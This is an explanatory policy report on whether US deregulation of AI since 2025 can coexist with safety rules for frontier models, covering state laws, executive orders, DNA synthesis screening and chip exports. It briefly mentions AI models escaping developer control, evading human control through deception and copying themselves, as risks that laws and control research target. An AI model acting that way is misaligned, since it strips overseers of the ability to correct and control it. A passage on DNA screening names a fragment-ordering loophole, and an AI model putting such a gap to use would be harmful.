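# Can deregulation and rapid AI adoption be reconciled with safety rules for frontier AI?

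## What frontier AI, deregulation and guardrails mean in this debate

Deregulation has been the stated aim of United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency. His administration has withdrawn federal rules, encouraged companies and government offices to adopt AI quickly, and tried to stop states from writing their own rules. Over the same period, the most capable AI systems have become able to do serious harm. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the White House then briefly explored having the government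 review such models before release, a first under Trump. In June, the White House settled for a voluntary arrangement.

The open question is whether a government can remove barriers to AI in general while holding the makers of the most dangerous models to safety rules. The answer depends a good deal on which models, rules and kind of deregulation a person means.

### Frontier models and the companies that train them

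An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A company could not tell from that description whether a law covered its model, so legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which a rule takes effect.

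The main American example is *California SB 53* (2025), a state law that took effect in January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It defines a "foundation model" as one that learns from a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and adapts to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total, including any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

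The European Union set its threshold for the heaviest duties at 10²⁵ operations, ten times lower than California's, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's threshold and around fifteen between the two. Mythos was not among the three. Either it fell below the threshold, which would make computation a poor sign of danger, or Epoch AI had no estimate for it, which would mean that outsiders cannot easily check whom the law covers.

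Trump's executive order of June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose skill at cyber operations passes a classified threshold. The order would therefore cover a small, efficient model with strong hacking skills that falls outside California's law, and exclude a very large model with weak hacking skills that the law covers.

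Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A government that wants changes to an open-weight model therefore has to order them before release. It can still order changes to a closed model after release, because that model runs only on computers the developer controls.

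Laws on frontier models deal with a narrow class of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count. European rules also cover violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. The American definition leaves out most other complaints about AI, such as biased hiring tools or lost jobs, and a politician's views on those can differ from their views on catastrophic risk.

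"Guardrail" is the vaguest of the three terms. It can mean any measure intended to keep the development or use of AI within safe limits, whether or not the law requires it. The accord on internal controls and audits that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is therefore a guardrail, even though it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish "safety guardrails" for AI, but the poll result doesn't show whether they want a law or would accept voluntary commitments.

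On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" still means a system far more capable than any human, and the proposals to ban it use that meaning.

### Four kinds of deregulation

A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined four policies that often share one name. A government can pursue any of them without the others.

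Repealing safety duties is the most literal kind of deregulation. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023 to promote safe and trustworthy AI. The revocation, recorded in CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to the United States Code, did not speed up building permits or bind the states.

Easing building permits concerns land, power and environmental review. In July 2025 Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which covers data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work, and the power plants, transmission lines and chips they need. It directs agencies to offer federal land, find exemptions from lengthy environmental review and arrange loans or grants. It does not change model developers' duties. Biden had also sought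 faster building in his last week as president, while his safety order was still in force. *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) promised data centres built "with speed and scale". Trump revoked both of Biden's orders and replaced the one on building with his own.

Policies that promote AI use can also include rules for it. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). OMB told federal agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI, but also to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI", meaning systems whose use could have significant effects on the public.

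The last kind is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law and stops states from legislating. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls on Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and repeals no federal safety duty. Preemption can also be combined with new duties. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

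Repeal and preemption directly remove safety rules. Faster construction and wider use of AI do not, but they increase the risks because new data centres make larger training runs possible and wide use exposes more people when a model fails.

### The ladder of government roles

A government that accepts some responsibility for frontier models can choose from roles that range roughly from no involvement to a veto.

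1. Leave companies alone. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took this line in September 2026: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Ordinary criminal law still applies, and the June 2026 order tells prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers.

2. Inform. Agencies publish guidance, develop methods of measurement and share intelligence about threats, and companies may ignore all of it. The Action Plan proposed a centre that would pass warnings about AI security to the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure.

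3. Test. Government specialists examine a model, usually before its release. The June order invites developers to give access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with five companies. Testing yields knowledge. By itself it gives no official the power to act on a bad result.

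4. Require disclosure. Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, its plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The state does not grade the plan. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for its content.

5. Require audits. An outside party checks whether the developer does what its plan or the law demands. Illinois made this a duty in 2026, whereas legislators in California and New York took it out of their bills before passage. The companies in the September accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but theirs is a pledge.

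6. Order corrections. Officials can make a developer fix, halt or withdraw a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

7. License. Nobody may release a model, or in stricter versions train one, without prior permission. OpenAI argued openly for licensing in 2023. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would now introduce it, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain.

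If guardrails go no further than audits, the developer still decides when to release a model. An official with the power to order corrections can overrule that decision, and people argue most fiercely about this power.

Governments do not have to adopt these measures in order. Washington tests models but does not require disclosure, while California does the reverse. A government's formal position also does not always match its practice. The June order states that it authorises no licensing requirement, yet ten days later the government used export controls to cut off access to Mythos and its sibling Fable for people without US citizenship. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing bill as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

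### Three positions

Opponents of new regulation argue that rules should wait until harm is proven, because rules against harms that may never happen would slow American companies in a race with China. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May 2026 because he disliked the draft of what became the June order, and that he told reporters he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead".

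A middle group believes that light duties for the largest developers are compatible with speed. Their model is SB 53, which relies on transparency, exempts small companies from its main duties and lets each developer choose its own methods.

Others want strong binding rules before companies train models with even more computation. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican, would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

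Party affiliation only loosely predicts these views. The vice president spoke in September of working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, is co-sponsoring a bill for government testing, and the SAFE AI Act grew out of a plan that a Republican helped release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

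### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe AI | CustomsMobile |
| June 2024 | The European Union enacts its AI Act | CSIS |
| September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047 | CSIS |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | CustomsMobile |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | CSET |
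| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Morrison Foerster |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 on state AI laws | Federal Register |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives Mythos a restricted release | CSIS |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | Federal Register |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies and Trump sign the Accord on Super Intelligence | Mascellino |
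| 19 November 2026 | Three House members release the outline of a bipartisan safety bill | Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces deadlines for the accord's commitments | Stan |

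## Which federal safety measures were removed, kept or replaced

The deregulation programme ended one compulsory federal safeguard for frontier developers, the duty to report large training runs and safety test results to the government. Most other measures from the Biden years were voluntary guidance, unfinished proposals or government research, and much of that work continued under new names. In 2025 the administration withdrew the rule on screening DNA orders, left researchers without a settled replacement for eighteen months, and then issued a stricter rule.

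### What Order 14110 required of developers

Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2023) aimed its strictest provisions at "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters (which include the weights) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Models with these abilities met the definition even if developers added safeguards to stop users from exploiting them.

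The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Any company developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from attack. It also had to report who owned and held the weights, how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities and flaws. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, the company had to include any results it had on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's potential to copy itself.

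The order also set a provisional compute threshold, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. The reports were due for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California's SB 53 later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could change all of these figures as the technology advanced.

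None of these measures could stop a release, because the order set no test that a model had to pass. Its reporting rules also gave no official the power to block a training run. Companies had to send reports to the government but did not have to publish them. The reports gave the government early notice, because the duty to report began when a company planned a training run, before it had a product to sell.

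Other provisions directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. The rules would also have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to check their customers' identities.

The rest of the order's safety chapter assigned tasks to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidelines for red-team testing, secure software development and the risks of generative AI. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security was to assess how AI might help people make weapons of these kinds, and to recommend how to regulate or oversee the training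 and release of risky models. Agencies responsible for power, water, finance and other critical infrastructure had to assess AI risks in their sectors every year.

### Which duties were in force by January 2025

The reporting duty had taken effect by then, but only provisionally. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun requiring the reports under the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. The rules for cloud companies also remained a proposal.

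The federal bodies had made more progress on their own assignments. NIST published its guide to generative AI risks in July 2024, as voluntary advice. Biden signed the national security memorandum that the order had called for. The memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered how defence and intelligence agencies should use and secure AI. The White House had also published a framework for screening DNA orders.

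When Trump revoked the order on his first day, he ended a duty on developers that was already in effect. It required little paperwork, but it was the only one that gave officials a legal right to see test results. The revocation also stopped the department from making it a permanent rule.

### Order 14179 and the review of Biden's measures

The legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* show that Order 14148 revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. People often credit the revocation to Order 14179, issued three days later, as does Trump's own order of December 2025 in the Federal Register. Order 14179 instead dealt with everything that agencies had produced while Biden's order was in force.

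The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Three presidential advisers had to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Order 14110 and identify those that conflicted with or obstructed the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

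Order 14179 required each safeguard to be consistent with the goal of US dominance in AI, but abolished none by name. Because the order listed national security among the purposes of dominance, officials who wanted to keep a measure could defend it on security grounds. That may help explain why work on weapons, hacking and foreign models continued while concerns about bias and misinformation lost official support.

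### What the Action Plan removes

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, justifies the revocation by saying that Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The White House objected mainly to where the order was heading. Biden's order had imposed little on developers, but it did point towards more regulation. Besides the study of how to regulate risky models, it told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

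The plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. This is one of the best-known deletions, but it has the least practical effect because it removes no company's obligations. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* also points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The deletion does show companies which risks the government no longer wants them to weigh, and those that follow the framework closely may stop considering them.

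The review of past enforcement goes further because it affects obligations that already bind companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. Under the plan, it must check that investigations begun under Biden do not advance legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It must also review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, from any administration, and seek to change or cancel those that impose such a burden. In December 2025 the commission set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate large numbers of customer reviews. The order concerned consumer protection rather than catastrophic risk, but its reversal shows that the plan could undo a binding order as well as change an official document.

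The plan called for federal agencies that award AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not define "prudent". Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025.

Although the plan promises fewer rules, it also adds one about how developers' models behave. The government should buy only from frontier language model developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological ...". This condition affects only companies that sell to the government.

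### What the Action Plan adds for safety

The plan's safety proposals are more substantial than its opening pages suggest, and most of them are in the later chapters (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). They cover much of what Biden's order had assigned to federal bodies, including test facilities, evaluation methods and the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the plan, NIST and its testing centre are to publish guidelines for agencies to test their own AI systems, and to develop the science of measuring what models can do. The centre should also evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The main change from 2023 is that officials now depend on developers' cooperation, whereas Biden's order required developers to supply their test results. This part of the plan is in operation through the centre's agreements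 with developers.

The plan proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for high-risk technology. The programme would study interpretability (what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), ways of controlling AI systems, and ways of making them resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The plan's reason is that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes it hard to trust AI where lives are at stake. Such research could eventually make other safeguards work better, since auditors could examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The plan does not limit what developers may release while the research is under way.

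Several of the plan's proposals concern security. New technical standards would protect data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies from the most capable foreign states. Federal agencies would help developers guard their models against hackers and disloyal employees. The plan would also add AI failures to the government's existing procedures for cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would revise its response playbooks so that an agency's security chief consults its AI chief when an AI system fails.

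The government has carried out some of these measures much more fully than others. The plan sets no deadline or budget for the interpretability programme or the revised playbooks, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for them. In January 2026, the House Science Committee was still asking which recommendations within its remit mattered most, in the questions it set out for a hearing (*Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). Biosecurity has the clearest result, a published federal policy with penalties attached.

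### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA sequences from a supplier's website, and the supplier synthesizes the DNA chemically and mails it to them. Some laboratories make their own with benchtop synthesizers. A person who wanted to build a dangerous virus could use either route, and a capable AI model could help with steps that used to require an expert. Screening adds a check before a digital design is turned into physical DNA. The supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and verifies the customer's identity.

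It is an unusual AI safeguard because it places no requirements on AI developers and works the same way whether a would-be attacker used a closed American model, a foreign one or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

US policy on nucleic acid screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010, and Biden's order later made screening a condition of research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House OSTP followed in April 2024 with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Scientists with federal life sciences grants were to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened, and suppliers could show compliance by attesting that they did. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. Agencies then had to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's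 *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's office for emergency preparedness.

The Action Plan, two months later, asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The new policy took until 5 November 2026, fifteen months past the deadline in Trump's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, explains how it works:

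- Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) or more with a screening tool that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
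- NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening tools by trying to get past them.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

On paper, the policy is tougher than the framework it replaced, but it does not take full effect until October 2027. Until then, much depends on NIST, whose duties under the policy are subject to available funding.

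*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises coverage in *Science* in which biosecurity experts gave the policy a qualified welcome. Drew Endy of Stanford University regarded the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said an attacker could get round the rules by ordering many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and joining them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many devices already in laboratories. Researchers can also alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

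Its largest gap is that companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that screen nothing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and there are bipartisan bills in both chambers. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. Major American synthesis companies also support a law covering the whole market, since firms that screen now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

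Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only within the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American market rules to affect suppliers abroad too, because they would have to meet those rules to sell to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but less so for a small foreign supplier with no American customers, which is presumably the kind an attacker would look for.

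### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Like DNA screening, the 2026 clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities protects the public without restricting any developer. Such a clearinghouse gathers reports of software flaws and passes them to the people who can repair them. The Action Plan had called for something similar in 2025, when it asked federal agencies to share their knowledge of AI vulnerabilities with private companies.

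The need for a clearinghouse grew once models such as Mythos could find thousands of software flaws. This ability helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one. A clearinghouse helps defenders by shortening the time between discovery and repair. It is easy to reconcile with deregulation because it doesn't delay AI companies. However, it cannot help with flaws that only an attacker has found, and organisations that run old software still have to install the repairs. Hospitals and small utilities often have few technical staff and may fall behind even if warnings arrive quickly.

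### Chip exports as a safety measure

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control many steps in making them. Export controls can therefore limit who trains such models. They are a safety measure in the narrow sense that they keep powerful AI from rival states, but they do not address how models behave at home.

The Action Plan called for stricter controls on chips. It proposed using features on the chips to verify their location, so officials could tell when smugglers had moved them to a forbidden country. It also recommended more checks on buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion, and new controls on the components of chip-making machines. Allies that undercut American controls could face tariffs.

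In its last days the Biden administration issued a rule that capped sales of advanced chips to most countries. The rule also covered frontier AI itself, by requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. Allowing these sales is hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of "denying our foreign adversaries access" to computing power.

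The administration had dropped a licensing rule for model weights, but in June 2026 it used the same body of law to cut off non-citizens' access to Mythos and Fable. It still had that power after deregulation, but no published rule let companies know in advance when officials would use it.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Status before 2025 | Status now | Binding or voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
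| Reports on large training runs, clusters and test results | In force under the Defense Production Act; permanent rule proposed | No federal duty | Binding until January 2025 |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Proposed | Order behind the proposal no longer in force | Never took effect |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Available since 2023 | Still in use; the plan orders some deletions | Voluntary |
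| Government testing of frontier models | Agreements with developers | Agreements with five companies | Voluntary |
| FTC orders against AI companies | In force | Under review; the Rytr order is gone | Binding while they last |
| DNA synthesis screening | Funding condition, with suppliers attesting to compliance | New policy with verification, in full force from October 2027 | Binding for recipients of federal funds |
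| Interpretability research | Part of general research funding | The plan proposes a Pentagon programme | No duty for developers |
| AI incident response | General procedures for cyberattacks | The plan proposes revised playbooks | No duty for developers |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | None | Created in 2026 | No restriction on developers |
| Chip export controls | Licences for advanced chips | Licences continue; Biden's worldwide rule dropped | Binding |

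### Deregulation or a change of method?

Critics say the programme presents the removal of rules as a boost to innovation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) argues that, compared with Europe and even with some Chinese rules, the United States "has little red tape to remove". The record of Order 14110 supports this for frontier developers, because their one federal safety duty was to send reports, and ending it cannot have saved them much time.

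Supporters answer that the administration removed unproven burdens and kept the security work. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the plan as a roadmap for private-sector innovation. Vice President JD Vance had argued in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies. That worry is reasonable for complicated rules in general, but it fits the reporting duty badly, because the threshold of 10²⁶ operations meant the duty applied to the largest companies and spared every small one.

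Business leaders mostly praised other parts of the plan. In statements collected by the American Presidency Project, the chip designer Arm welcomed faster data centre construction and more exports, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, backed permitting reform. The government could have done all of this while keeping the reporting duty.

The supporters' case is stronger on the security work. The new DNA policy has penalties that Biden's framework lacked, and government testing continued. Overall, the programme moved protection away from the developer and towards the points where harm would occur, such as a DNA supplier or unpatched software. Those defences also work against models from developers that ignore American law.

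However, they give officials no early warning. Under Biden's order, the government would have learned of a planned training run months before the model existed. Under the June 2026 order, developers may offer officials a look at a finished model shortly before its release. Companies that already cooperate will probably tell the government much the same under either system. But a developer that doesn't want to share its test results had to report them in 2024, and federal law no longer requires it to.

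## Does regulation cost a country its lead in AI?

Opponents of new duties on frontier developers mainly object that China is close behind, and that a rule that slows American companies would let Chinese ones take the lead. If they are right, even a light duty could do more harm than good.

### The case for putting speed first

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes many of the people who argue that regulation would cost the United States its lead in AI, and argues against them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." Two weeks later Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry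 just as it's taking off". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted to beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In September 2026 Speaker Johnson used the same reasoning against a moratorium on AI development, saying that with one "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call).

People who make the strongest version of this argument accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that someone will build very powerful systems whatever Washington does, so American restraint would only change who builds them first. The winner could use its system to develop the next one faster, strengthen its defences and set terms for everybody else. An authoritarian government would use the same head start for surveillance and coercion, and might take less care to prevent accidents. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the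 Senate in 2023 that AI would pose grave threats to national security within two to three years. He also said a pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". On this view, a rule can make the world more dangerous even if it makes American models somewhat safer.

Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three premises hold: a lead gained through speed lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead ends up more secure than if it had kept them.

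### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's evidence on the first premise comes mostly from 2024 and early 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. China did this with about a tenth of America's AI computing power and less than a tenth of its private AI investment.

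Abiri gives several reasons why know-how spreads so quickly. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years. In 2023, developers released about two thirds of new foundation models openly. Researchers also change employers often and take their methods with them. DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training a model comparable to one that cost an American company about $100 million, although DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher.

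These figures are now out of date, and percentages on a test where both countries' models score near the maximum are a poor guide to who is ahead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in time instead. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first closed model on public sale to score as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

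The size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, but 93 days behind 29 days later, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. As Raschka notes, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is larger.

Other general measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Scores on public tests may therefore understate the gap.

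The gap is also wider in hacking, the skill that worries governments most now. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026) published this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the earlier GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for previous open-weight models. In July 2026 the British and American testing centres jointly examined Kimi K3, which scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

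All these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Ergo is American, and a Chinese company or government office could have a stronger model that it has not released. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the figures are a reasonable guide to what China's released models can do.

They support Abiri on one point. No company or country has kept a particular ability to itself for long, and within a year, perhaps within three or four months, a model that anyone can download will probably be able to do whatever an American model can do today.

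However, they do not show that leads disappear. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The followers have stayed roughly two to six months back for more than two years because the leaders have kept improving too. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep getting better at valuable work. A lead like this is short but can be renewed, so it is worth much less than the permanent dominance some politicians promise, but more than Abiri's article suggests when it describes advantages as evaporating in months.

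Computing power probably does more to renew the American lead than the absence of rules does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. If that imbalance is the source of the lead, then selling China advanced chips, as Trump has agreed to do, endangers it more directly than asking American companies for test results. Abiri doubts that export controls work, and points out that DeepSeek trained its model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with them. But a developer that has learned to use a small number of chips well could do even more with a larger supply.

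### How much rules slow developers down

The United States leads by about three months, which makes the effect of a rule easier to judge. If a government test delayed every American model by 30 days while developers kept training their next models, a 93-day lead would shrink to 63 days, and the loss would not grow with later releases. A rule that slowed the research itself by a tenth would be more serious, because the country would lose about 36 days a year and its whole lead in two and a half years.

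A rule's requirements determine which of these cases it resembles. Publishing a safety plan takes staff time but does not delay any research. Limits on how fast models may gain capabilities, like those the SAFE AI Act would allow, slow development on purpose. Johnson's warning about a moratorium, the most extreme case, does not show that a disclosure law would have a similar effect.

Nobody has yet measured what safety duties cost a frontier developer, so both sides rely on examples from other industries. The best evidence for opponents of regulation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that has limited how companies collect and use personal data since May 2018.

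In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues studied the privacy law's effect on mobile apps, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Comparing this with an estimate of the long-run market without the law, the economists concluded that it had reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third. Much of this loss came from apps that were never launched. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when they launch half as many, some of the missing apps would have been successful.

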